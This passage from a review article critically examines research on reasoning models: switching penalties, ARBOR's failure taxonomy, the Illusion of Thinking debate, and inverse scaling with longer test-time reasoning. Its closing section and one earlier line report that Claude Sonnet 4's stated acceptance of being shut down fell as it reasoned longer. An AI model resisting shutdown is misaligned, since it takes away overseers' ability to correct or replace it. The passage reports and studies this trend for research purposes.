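Accuracy rose in every row, but it did not rise more where switching fell more. The largest gain, 5.8 points, came with the smallest reduction. Among the harder tests, switching tokens fell by about two thirds on GPQA and by more than half in R1's AIME run, but accuracy rose by only 1.5 and 1.0 points. The 5.8-point gain was also measured on the model and type of problem that the researchers had used to choose the settings. On those tuning problems, accuracy ranged from 35.2% to 39.8% without a clear pattern as the settings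 varied. It was 39.8% with β at 600 and 37.1% with β at 700, so a difference of one or two points means little.

The paper also reports that the penalty lowered the underthinking score, from 40.6% to 35.8% for QwQ on AIME. Correct responses count as zero here, so higher accuracy alone lowers the score. Dividing by the share of wrong responses gives the average score among them, which fell only from about 66% to 64%.

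In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tested the penalty on four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Averaged over four benchmarks, it raised accuracy by between 0.05 and 1.75 points and changed the number of tokens by about 1%. On AIME 2024, it raised accuracy for three of the models but lowered it by 3.8 points for the fourth, Qwen3-8B.

### Holding on only to promising lines

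A penalty on switching that ignores the quality of the current line also discourages justified switches. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore aims to intervene only when the abandoned line looks good. It detects words such as "alternatively" and passes the preceding thought to a process reward model, which scores partial reasoning. If the score exceeds 0.7, the method deletes the switch, returns to the end of the old thought and inserts a prompt urging the reasoning model to explore that thought further. It does this at most three times per problem.

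Reported accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 40.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and from 79.5% to 86.7% for QwQ-32B. When the researchers inserted the prompt at every switch, up to the same limit of three, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 18.9%, slightly below the 20.0% it reached without any intervention. Taken at face value, these results mean that staying with a line longer helps if there is a way to identify which lines are worth continuing.

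The experiments with the score threshold make these gains hard to believe, however. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024:

| Model | No intervention | Threshold 0.69 | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 63.3% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
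| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

Moving the threshold 0.01 above or below 0.70 removed most or all of the gain and left three of the five models worse than with no intervention. A change that small should alter the decision for only a few thoughts. Zhang, Wu and colleagues treat 0.70 as optimal, but such a narrow peak in all five models looks more like the result of chance variation between runs, or of choosing the threshold on the test problems themselves.

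The SmartSwitch paper states that it averages 32 responses per problem, yet every SmartSwitch score on AIME corresponds to a whole number of problems out of thirty, which would rarely happen with such an average. If the scores come from one response per problem, their standard error is 6 to 9 points, about as large as most of the reported gains on AIME 2024.

Peng and colleagues offer a better test of whether a line was promising. They split a trace into thoughts wherever the next step opens with a switching phrase, or where the model's predictions become unusually uncertain on both sides of a step boundary. Then they give the same model the question and one of its own thoughts, and let it continue to an answer while making it almost impossible to write words such as "wait", "but" and "however". If the answer is right, the thought counts as promising. Unlike Wang and colleagues' judges, the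 model that continues the thought is the one that abandoned it, and it does not know the answer.

The training method, SteadyThought, uses these continuations as examples. For each promising thought, it makes the direct continuation more likely and the original remainder of the trace, with all its switches, less likely. The training problems are mathematical. The results, averaged over MATH500, AIME 2024, GSM8K and a set of programming problems, were as follows:

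| Model | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | −30.0% | +1.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | −34.5% | +4.00 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | −19.3% | +2.30 |
| Qwen3-32B | −20.4% | +2.93 |

The reduction in tokens is clearer than the gain in accuracy. Much of Qwen3-8B's 4.00-point gain comes from the programming problems, where accuracy rose from 71.8% to 83.2%. The switching penalty raised accuracy by 9.3 points on the same problems while changing the token count by less than 1%, so the untrained model's score was probably low by chance. Without the programming problems, Qwen3-8B gained about 1.5 points.

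The test for promising thoughts also passes lines of reasoning that contributed nothing. On an easy question, the model may reach the right answer from almost any starting text, and its original continuation may only have rechecked an answer it already had. The saving for Qwen3-8B was 64% on grade-school problems and 30% on AIME, which suggests the training removes a good deal of overthinking along with any underthinking.

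Training a model to persist could also make it stick to wrong lines. To test this, the researchers collected traces whose first thought was mistaken and had each model continue from there. After training, the recovery rate rose from 13.2% to 20.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 23.5% to 26.6% for Qwen3-8B, and both models wrote shorter continuations. The trained models did not lose their ability to change course, and these results are better evidence for selective persistence than those of SmartSwitch.

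### Traces as trees of states

All of these methods detect a switch from wording or uncertainty and then estimate whether the abandoned line was any good. Some tasks have rules strict enough for a program to determine whether a partial solution can still lead to a correct one. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three such types of task: logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic), the 24 Game (combining four numbers to make 24), and planning tasks such as stacking blocks (PlanBench).

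ARBOR builds a tree for every trace in three stages:

1. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, labels each step as one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a case, verifying a result or rejecting it. It agreed with the reference labels on at least 89% of steps, under a scoring rule that ignores distinctions with no effect on the tree.
2. A fixed program applies each operation to the tree. Results become nodes, assumptions open branches and rejections close them.
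3. The program compares each step with the tree as it stood before that step and checks it against eleven types of failure.

One 24 Game trace starts from 1, 7, 8 and 12. The model considers 12 × 2 and tries to make 2 from 1 and 7, then drops the idea after a few steps and computes 12 − 8. But 12 × 2 would have worked, because 8 − 7 + 1 is 2, so ARBOR records a branch abandonment. If no combination of the remaining numbers had made 2, the same change would have been a justified switch.

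Li and colleagues analyzed 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B. The table lists all eleven failures with two measures of harm. The first is the median share of the trace that the failure affects. For an abandonment, this is everything the model writes before returning to the line, or up to the end if it never returns. For an unsupported deduction, it is mostly the later work built on the mistake. The second measure is an odds ratio, where 2 means the odds of a wrong answer are twice as high in traces with the failure as in traces of the same length on the same task without it.

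| Failure | What the model does | Share of trace affected | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Repetition* | | | |
| Re-derivation | Derives a result again | 0.3% | 0.98 |
| Derivation after pruning | Builds on a hypothesis it has rejected | 0.4% | 0.66 |
| Redundant re-verification | Rechecks a result when nothing has changed | 0.3% | 0.37 |
| Subgoal churn | Returns to a subgoal without progress | 0.3% | 1.28 |
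| *Underthinking* | | | |
| Branch abandonment | Leaves a hypothesis that could still succeed | 20.8% | 1.07 |
| Subgoal abandonment | Drops an achievable subgoal for good | 46.7% | 1.24 |
| Post-answer attempt | Searches on while holding a correct solution | 0.7% | 0.08 |
| *Unsupported deduction* | | | |
| Premature finalization | Commits to an answer its own results contradict | 4.9% | 10.12 |
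| Infeasible derivation | Derives something its results do not permit | 2.6% | 2.90 |
| False rejection | Rejects a workable hypothesis for a false reason | 37.5% | 0.87 |
| False verdict | Records a check with the wrong outcome | 0.4% | 1.70 |

Li and colleagues count the post-answer attempt as underthinking because the model leaves a finished solution, but this behavior belongs with reasoning past a correct answer. Its odds ratio is low because a model must find a correct solution before it can leave one.

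### Half of the flagged switches were justified

In the same trees, half of the steps with a switching word across the three tasks left a branch that could no longer succeed (58% on the logic puzzles, 51% on the planning tasks and 47% in the 24 Game). A penalty on these words therefore suppresses justified backtracking about as often as it keeps the model on a workable line. This may explain why the penalty's gains were small and why urging the model on at every switch did not help. ARBOR itself recorded only 3.3% of the steps with a switching word as abandonments.

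However, ARBOR is much less reliable on underthinking than on other failures. Four natural language processing researchers checked samples of the flagged steps and confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions and 64% of the repetitions, but only 32% of the abandonments (14 of 44). Using switching words to flag abandonments did nearly as well, at 27% (12 of 44), so the paper's claim that ARBOR detects failures more accurately than simpler signals has little support for underthinking.

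A reader often can't tell from the text whether an abandoned branch would have worked. The reviewers were undecided on eleven cases. After the researchers showed them ARBOR's history of each branch and its verdict, they settled nine and agreed with the verdict in seven of those. A program can establish only that a solution exists somewhere below the branch. A reader might still not call the branch promising, because Qwen3-8B might have had little chance of finding that solution.

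### Lost tokens or wrong answers

In ARBOR's data, abandoning a workable line mostly wastes tokens, while unsupported deductions lead to wrong answers. In the 24 Game, the path to the answer included an infeasible derivation for 65% of the wrong answers and 1% of the correct ones. In one example, the model computes 6 / (10 − 8) = 3 and then 8 × 3 = 24, which uses the 8 twice. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of such errors on every task. When the model abandoned a workable line, it often returned to it later (in 71% of cases in the 24 Game, 43% on the logic puzzles and 22% on the planning tasks) or found an answer another way.

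Li and colleagues also compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, which Wang and colleagues did not do. Among 785 problems with both right and wrong traces, an infeasible derivation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 4.6. The odds ratio for branch abandonment was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.02, so there is no sign that it made a wrong answer more likely. If underthinking were a main cause of wrong answers, branch abandonment should have raised the odds too.

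Two features of the analysis may hide some of the harm from abandoning branches. The pooled odds ratio of 1.07 combines opposite results, since abandonment was associated with right answers in the 24 Game and wrong ones on the planning tasks. Trying many combinations quickly is a reasonable way to play the 24 Game, but planning requires completing a long chain of steps. The main comparison also controls for trace length. If abandoning a branch makes a trace longer, and longer traces are wrong more often, the estimate leaves out that part of the harm.

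The token figures, by contrast, overstate the problem. The 20.8% for branch abandonment counts everything the model wrote while away from the branch, including work that led to the answer by another route. If the reviewers were right to reject two thirds of the flagged abandonments, both measures include false alarms as well as real cases.

The premature finalization ratio of 10.12 is largely true by definition, because the failure is defined as committing to an answer that fails a test. When Li and colleagues counted only commitments that the model made partway and later revised, the ratio dropped to 2.1. In false rejection, the model gives an explicit but mistaken reason for closing a workable branch. It re-entered such branches only about 5% of the time. A method that relies on the wording would treat a false rejection as a justified switch, although it wastes more of the trace than a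 silent abandonment.

Qwen3 models abandoned branches at about the same rate at 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, while infeasible derivations became rarer between the smallest model and the middle one. In the 24 Game, most abandonments happened soon after the model opened a new idea, before it had tried any steps under that idea or judged it. Li and colleagues propose applying the switching penalty only at such moments, but they have not tested this. Their results cover only Qwen3 and puzzles with a finite number of states, so they may not carry over to competition mathematics, where Wang and colleagues found the problem.

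### Writing less as puzzles get harder

A model can also stop too early by ending its trace. Wang and colleagues mention word puzzles from an American radio quiz on which models write "I give up" partway through and then submit a wrong answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, reported a more systematic version in reasoning models, using puzzles that can be enlarged one step at a time. As the puzzles grew, the models reasoned for longer up to a point, beyond which accuracy collapsed and the traces became shorter, although the models had tokens left.

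One of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks has $2^N - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the models had run into their output limits. Its corrected version estimated ten tokens per move, up from five in an earlier version.

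The strength of the objection depends on how often the model has to write out the list of moves. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens if the model writes the list once. If it has to write out the whole list again at every step, as the comment considers, the total grows with the square of the number of moves and reaches about 325,000 tokens. A limit of 64,000 tokens would leave room for up to twelve disks if the model writes the list once, but only six if it repeats the list at every step.

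*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks, where *The Illusion of Thinking* had found almost complete collapse. It allowed 30,000 tokens, enough for the output lengths in the original study, and concluded that token limits were not the main constraint. Token limits may therefore explain failures on the largest puzzles, but not those at eight disks.

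The second objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, *N* pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a boat that holds *k* people, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the puzzle can be solved only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. Six pairs therefore cannot cross in a boat for three, but the original study included such cases and counted them as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues replied that accuracy mostly collapsed much earlier, from three pairs, where the solution takes only eleven moves. Their reply supports the finding of early failure, but the results for the impossible puzzles must still be discarded.

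*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also found that token use dropped sharply once a puzzle exceeded what the models could do, and suggests that they implicitly recognized this and reduced their effort. If so, stopping early saved tokens without reducing accuracy. To show that the models were underthinking, one would have to make them continue on the puzzles where they stopped early and find that they then succeed.

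Other evidence suggests that models would not do better by staying with a promising idea for longer. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving a model the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not improve its performance. Critics suggested that models had already memorized that procedure, so the researchers repeated the test on a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, and again saw no improvement. A model that fails even when given the procedure is failing to carry it out, and neither more searching nor more persistence would fix that.

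Errors that accumulate over many steps may explain why longer traces go wrong, and they can also make accuracy collapse suddenly without any change in effort. Suppose a model makes a mistake on one move in a thousand and never corrects it. It then solves the Tower of Hanoi 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. These numbers are illustrative, but *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same explanation for the Tower of Hanoi. It tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine types of puzzle, and reports that limits of this type persist as complexity grows.

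The strongest models of late 2026 do not seem to reason too little on hard tasks in general. In *TuringSpace*, the stronger models reasoned more on hard tasks than on easy ones. *TuringSpace* also ran four models at every effort setting, and more reasoning helped only some of them.

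## Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The drops in accuracy described so far were mostly a few points, on benchmarks not designed to produce them. To look for larger drops, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to lower accuracy. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program. They tested nine reasoning models, all from the first half of 2025: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI, and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and R1. They ran R1 in a compressed (4-bit) version, which may not behave exactly like the original.

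The term "inverse scaling" originally referred to model size. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) studies tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One task redefines a symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and tests whether the model uses the new meaning. Some of the trends reversed at larger sizes, so McKenzie and colleagues consider such trends less reliable for predicting the behavior of larger models than people had assumed. Gema and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and vary how long it reasons.

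### Two ways to get a longer trace

In the controlled setup, the researchers request a given amount of reasoning. They prompt Claude and the open-weight models with a token budget of up to 16,384, a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and an instruction in capitals to use all of the thinking tokens. They also run these models with reasoning turned off. For OpenAI's models, they switch between low, medium and high effort. They then plot average accuracy at each budget against the average number of reasoning tokens the model actually wrote.

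In the natural setup, the prompt instructs the model to think step by step but doesn't specify a reasoning budget. The researchers sample five answers to each question, rank them from shortest to longest reasoning trace, and compare accuracy across the ranks.

Only the controlled setup can show that asking for more reasoning lowers accuracy. The researchers set the budget, so the model faces the same questions, with the same initial chance of getting confused, at every budget. But the request could also suggest that the question is a trick, for example when the model is told to spend thousands of tokens counting two pieces of fruit. A third, "cautioned" setup partly addresses this by giving the model a budget and telling it that it need not use all of it.

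The natural setup compares traces for the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain its results, but differences between samples can. As with the answers that Su and colleagues ranked by length, a long trace may result from an error rather than cause it.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model loses its way in 20% of its attempts at a question. Those attempts always end wrong and are always longer than the rest, and all the others end right. Accuracy by rank is then as follows:

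| Rank by length | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shortest of five | 100% |
| Second | 99% |
| Third | 94% |
| Fourth | 74% |
| Longest of five | 33% |

Accuracy falls by two thirds, although length caused none of the errors. Real attempts separate less cleanly, so the bias is smaller in practice.

A reader of the researchers' LessWrong post, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, objected that confusion might cause "both length and errors". The reader was commenting on the controlled setup, where the objection mostly fails because the researchers average over all the answers at each budget. The objection applies much better to the natural setup. In the December 2025 journal version of the paper, Gema and colleagues criticize Ghosal and colleagues' forced-continuation experiment because it does not reflect natural overthinking. The natural setup avoids this problem but cannot separate cause from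 effect.

### Counting two things

In the simplest task, a typical question tells the model that it has an apple and an orange, and that a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange. It then asks how many fruits the model has. The objects and the number of distracting statements vary, but the answer is always 2. Gema and colleagues wrote 2,500 questions with one to five numerical distractors, and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code instead.

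In the study, all the models were nearly perfect on the numerical version with little or no reasoning. As its reasoning traces grew, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both the controlled and the natural setup. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also became less accurate. Sonnet 3.7 declined even with a single distractor, while Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 declined only with several. All three also declined in the cautioned setup, so the instruction to use every token cannot fully explain the drop. This loss of accuracy with longer reasoning is the best-supported result in the study.

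One published example asks for the total number of games, given a board game and a video game. The distractors include a 13% probability that the games are imported, a friend's opinion that there are probably no more than 38 games, and a hint that the total is likely to be divisible by 2. With reasoning turned off, Opus 4 gives a short derivation in its answer and arrives at 2. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, its trace reaches 2 early but then treats the percentages as clues and multiplies 13 by 2 to get 26. It returns to 2 as the straightforward reading, then submits 26 because the word "calculate" seems to call for arithmetic.

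In this case of harmful overthinking, the model found the right answer twice and gave it up because it had not used every number in the question. Gema and colleagues observe that the models try to use all the information in the prompt. This can be a good habit, since an unused number in most exam problems is a sign of a mistake.

R1 showed a much larger drop. With five distractors in the natural setup, its accuracy was 70% on its shortest traces and 30% on its longest, but the controlled setup showed no clear trend. This is roughly what one would expect if R1 sometimes went wrong and wrote more as a result. The controlled setup could still have missed real harm from longer reasoning, because the first version of the paper describes the link between the requested budget and trace length as "modest".

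The two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, showed a similar pattern. In the controlled setup, their accuracy rose when they went from no reasoning to a little, then levelled off. In the natural setup, their longer traces were less accurate. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 stayed close to perfect in both setups, while o4-mini's accuracy fell slightly in the natural setup when there were several distractors.

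Results on the Python version show that the direction of a trend is a poor way to compare models. A typical snippet, irrelevant to the question about fruit, divides the factorial of 3 by the greatest common divisor of 8 and 12 and rounds down, giving 1. In the controlled setup, Opus 4's accuracy fell from near-perfect to about 80% as its reasoning got longer. OpenAI's models improved with more reasoning but were still less accurate than Opus 4 after its decline, so Opus 4 would be the better choice for this task despite its inverse scaling.

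Distractors lowered accuracy much more when they looked like part of a calculation. When the researchers replaced the numbers and code with statements about AI alignment, cognitive biases or philosophy, accuracy stayed nearly perfect at every reasoning length, and the largest drop was about two points. One of these statements included a false answer: that 90% of models agree with the user that there are four items.

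### Trivial questions dressed as famous puzzles

Gema and colleagues suspected that some wording leads a model to treat a question as hard. They wrote 812 simple questions that resemble well-known paradoxes. One describes a room of *n* people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are, which is 1. They note that Google DeepMind had used a similar question on a recruitment page to catch applicants who relied on language models.

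In the controlled setup, Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate on these questions as their reasoning got longer. Their traces often began by naming the paradox and then applied the solution to the famous problem, which the questions did not require.

o3's accuracy rose as the researchers added more irrelevant statements to the question. They attribute this to the question's resemblance to the birthday paradox, which o3 tries to solve when there are no distractors. Adding several makes the resemblance fade, so o3 answers the question it was asked.

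The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. OpenAI does not release o3's traces, so no one outside the company can check whether the model stopped recognizing the paradox. Extra statements also change the question's length and layout, and the version without distractors has only 92 questions. The result isn't an example of inverse scaling, because the question changed, not the amount of reasoning. The paper's abstract lists this weakness of OpenAI's models among five failures that appear "when models reason for longer", but in the natural setup o3's accuracy on these questions was fairly stable across reasoning lengths.

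### Predicting a student's grade

In the next task, which uses real data, the model predicts a student's grade, on a scale of 0 to 10, from the student's stress level and the hours they spend each day on study, sleep, exercise, social life and other activities. The researchers tested the model on 500 students, giving it either no examples or the data and grades of 8 or 16 other students. They measured the typical size of the error as the root mean square error.

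One student who studied 6.2 hours a day, slept 6.4 and spent 9 on physical activity had a grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. When it reasoned for longer, it focused on exhaustion and lack of sleep.

Gema and colleagues then measured the correlation between Opus 4's predictions and each feature of the student's day. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

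| Feature and condition | Real grades | Predicted, no reasoning | Predicted, smallest budget | Predicted, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours, no examples | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Sleep, no examples | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Study hours, 16 examples | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sleep, 16 examples | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without examples, Opus 4 gave less weight to study and more to sleep when it reasoned, and the correlation between its predictions and the real grades fell from 0.30 to 0.14. With 16 examples, the correlation stayed between 0.62 and 0.64 at every reasoning budget. In the traces, the model looks for similar students among the examples and starts from their grades.

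Most of the shift came from turning reasoning on. The weight on sleep rose by 0.23 between no reasoning and the smallest budget, but by only 0.04 between the smallest budget and the largest. The weight on study fell by 0.13 and then by 0.08 over the same two steps. The result therefore fits the heading "longer reasoning" only loosely, since a sixteenfold increase in the budget changed the weights rather little.

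The researchers describe the change as a move from reasonable assumptions to spurious ones. That is a little harsh, because a person asked to guess without seeing any data might well think that sleep predicts grades, though in this dataset it does not. No amount of reasoning could reveal which habits mattered among these particular students, because the prompt did not contain that information. As in the slot-machine comparison, the model got no feedback. It kept producing considerations and giving each new one some weight, with no way to test them. When the prompt supplied examples, the model could test its ideas against them.

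In the controlled setup without examples, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 got worse with more reasoning, Qwen3-32B got better, and the other four showed no clear trend. In the natural setup, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse. Examples removed the decline for every model except o3-mini. R1's results are hard to interpret because it sometimes gave the student's identification number as the grade, and the researchers capped the resulting errors.

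Researchers also tested the models with misleading examples. In an altered dataset, grades rise with study hours overall but fall with study hours within each group of students, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Errors were about 0.2 when the examples came from the same group as the test student, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different group. Reasoning length, which ranged from 100 to 20,000 tokens, made no difference in either case.

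### Logic puzzles, where the setups disagree

Zebra puzzles describe a row of people who each have a different hobby, sport, drink or other attribute, and give clues such as "the person who likes dancing is at the 6th position". The question asks for one fact, such as the position of the person who supports a certain football team. Gema and colleagues used 200 existing puzzles, with grids from 5×5 to 8×8. Assuming roughly 100 tokens per deduction, they estimate that the largest grid needs about 6,400 tokens if the model makes no mistakes.

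In the natural setup, all nine models were less accurate on their longer traces. In the controlled setup, according to the summary of results, accuracy rose for four models (the three Claude models and o3-mini) and showed no clear trend for the other five. The main text, however, describes Opus 4 as improving, then declining, then recovering. It also describes R1 as showing "pronounced inverse scaling", while the appendix describes R1's trend as flat or noisy.

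Gema and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the models, proposing that a model left to choose its own length drifts into unfocused exploration, while an explicit budget may keep it more disciplined. The simpler explanation is that mistakes make traces longer on zebra puzzles, because a wrong placement leads to contradictions. The longest traces would then be the least accurate even if longer reasoning always helped.

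Two published traces for the same 8×8 puzzle fit this account. The task is to find where the Tennessee Titans supporter sits, which is position 8. The clues require a squash player, a person who likes fishing and the Titans supporter to sit side by side in that order. In the shorter trace, of 6,205 tokens, the model runs into trouble, then finds that position 6 has a hobby but no sport yet, places the three at positions 6, 7 and 8, and answers correctly. In the longer trace, of 21,774 tokens, the model also considers positions 6, 7 and 8, but rejects them in its final answer because position 6 already has dancing and position 7 already has tennis. This is a mistake, because dancing is a hobby and squash is a sport, so they don't conflict. The model answers position 5.

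In ARBOR's terms, this is a false rejection. Errors like this one probably made the trace long. Stopping earlier would have helped only if the model had the right arrangement at that point and accepted it.

The abstract's claim that all models have difficulty "maintaining focus" on complex deduction is therefore based almost entirely on the natural setup. The controlled setup is more useful for deciding whether to request more reasoning on such puzzles. There, requesting more reasoning helped some models and did no clear harm to the rest.

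### How often accuracy fell

The paper's summary covers 90 combinations of nine models, five task versions and two setups. A trend counts as a rise or a fall only if accuracy changed by more than 2% (or the error in predicted grades by more than 0.05) and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The table counts the models in each category. "Neither" covers flat, saturated and noisy trends.

| Task | Controlled: fell | Controlled: rose | Controlled: neither | Natural: fell | Natural: rose | Natural: neither |
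|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting, Python distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 23 | 21 | 0 | 24 |

When the researchers set the reasoning budget, longer reasoning raised accuracy as often as it lowered it, and did neither in half of the combinations. When length varied by chance, accuracy fell with longer reasoning in 21 combinations and rose in none. If both setups measured the same effect, the second should have shown some improvements too. Their absence suggests that much of the inverse scaling in the second setup comes from confused attempts running long.

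Claude models account for eight of the eleven drops in accuracy in the controlled setup. Six of those eight are on counting questions that the models already answer almost perfectly without reasoning, so reasoning can lower accuracy on them but can hardly raise it.

The researchers designed these tasks to produce inverse scaling, so even the controlled figures would overstate how common it is elsewhere. They checked this by running Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on tasks made by others. On four sets of grade-school arithmetic problems, including GSM8K and a version of it with irrelevant facts added (GSM-IC), longer reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy. GSM-IC resembles the fruit questions, but its distractors are easy sentences on the same topic as the problem, while those in the fruit questions are harder than the question itself.

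The three models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on the arithmetic problems whatever the budget, which is less than they wrote on the counting questions. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was still rising at that length. The flat arithmetic results therefore show that accuracy did not fall at the lengths these models reached when asked to reason for longer, but not what would happen at 15,000 tokens.

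Gema and colleagues also ran the same three models on nine of the older inverse scaling tasks, and accuracy again mostly stayed flat or rose with longer reasoning. All three improved on a task that asks them to repeat an ungrammatical sentence exactly. Accuracy stayed above 98% on a task about a rule of logic that people often misapply. The only clear loss was on Memo Trap, which asks for an unexpected ending to a well-known phrase. Sonnet 4 did worse on it with reasoning than without, but its accuracy did not fall further as it reasoned longer. The tendencies that hurt larger models in 2023 evidently differ from those that hurt models when they reason longer.

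The study also used fifteen sets of safety-related questions, most of which showed flat or noisy trends. The main exception was Claude Sonnet 4's stated willingness to be turned off, which declined with longer reasoning.

The paper treats the absence of inverse scaling on existing benchmarks as a limitation of those benchmarks, but it is also evidence that the problem is hard to produce without questions built for the purpose. The paper acknowledges that most of its tasks are synthetic, though it suggests that this may understate how the same flaws would show up in practice. Long prompts full of loosely related documents are common, and they resemble the counting questions in that both contain irrelevant material.

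The age of the models also limits the conclusions. All nine date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. The results show that asking a strong reasoning model to think longer could make it worse at an easy task, but not how often that happens with the models of late 2026. Trends with model size have reversed before, as McKenzie and colleagues found.

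### Training the effect away

Longer reasoning could make a model worse because of a problem with long traces in general or because of how the model learned to write them. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence for the second explanation. Language models that answer multiple-choice questions about recordings often did better when they answered immediately than when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning made them worse still.

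Fan, Ren and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied missing premises) attribute the drop in accuracy to training that rewards only a correct answer in the right format. On a four-option question, a reasoning trace unrelated to the recording reaches the right answer a quarter of the time by chance. The reward then reinforces the whole trace, as with R1-Zero, and a longer trace gives the model more room to invent details that are not in the recording.

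Their method, CESAR, keeps the same type of reinforcement learning and adds three rewards for the trace itself:

$$R = 5R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{keywords}} + R_{\text{length}}$$

The consistency reward measures how many words the trace shares with the answer and with the question. The keyword reward counts technical terms about sound and signs of orderly reasoning, such as sequences, comparisons and words that mark a deduction. The length reward is 1 − *l*/256 for a trace of *l* tokens, so a trace of 64 tokens earns 0.75 and one of 192 earns 0.25. This difference of 0.5 is small next to the 5 points for a correct answer, and it matters mainly when all the attempts at a question are right or all are wrong.

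The researchers report that this training resolved the inverse scaling, so that reasoning now improved the model's answers. The model also outperformed GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a benchmark of audio understanding. The researchers tested it with the trace capped at different lengths, and they call the cap with the highest accuracy the "reasoning sweet spot". This peak suggests that training moved the point where further reasoning stops helping but did not remove it.

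The rewards are cruder than the paper's language about "genuine" reasoning implies. A model could earn the keyword reward by writing "first" and "therefore" in the right places. The consistency reward also favors short traces, because it divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the longer text. If an answer contains two key words and the trace mentions both, the score against the answer is 0.1 for a trace with 20 distinct words and 0.02 for one with 100. Two of the three added rewards therefore favor shorter traces, and some of the improvement may come from the model learning to write less.

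Even on that reading, the result matters for explaining inverse scaling, because the losses in these audio models depended on what the training had rewarded and were not an unavoidable consequence of reasoning at length. It is less certain that the same is true of Claude's fruit counting. The audio models wrote traces of at most a few hundred tokens and were bad at reasoning from the start, while Opus 4 was a strong reasoner that went wrong over thousands of tokens on questions it could already answer.

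## Stated preferences that change with longer reasoning

The study that found Claude's fruit-counting errors also included questions about the model itself, such as whether it would mind being turned off. Gema and colleagues took fifteen sets of these questions, 7,816 in total, from a collection that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2023. Gema's team used only the human-written questions, though a language model wrote much of the collection. The sets cover a model's willingness to cooperate with other AI systems, to accept changes to its goals and to give up power, wealth or quick rewards, as well as its knowledge of what kind of system it is.

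Each question offers two answers, one of which is labeled as safer. The score is the share of responses that match the label. In one question from the Survival Instinct set, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which must say whether it is okay with this. Saying it is okay counts as safe. The score does not measure honesty, so a model that preferred to stay on and admitted it would lose the point.

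### One clear trend

The researchers requested different amounts of reasoning from the same nine models as before and collected three responses to each question at each amount. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at 71% to 72% for R1.

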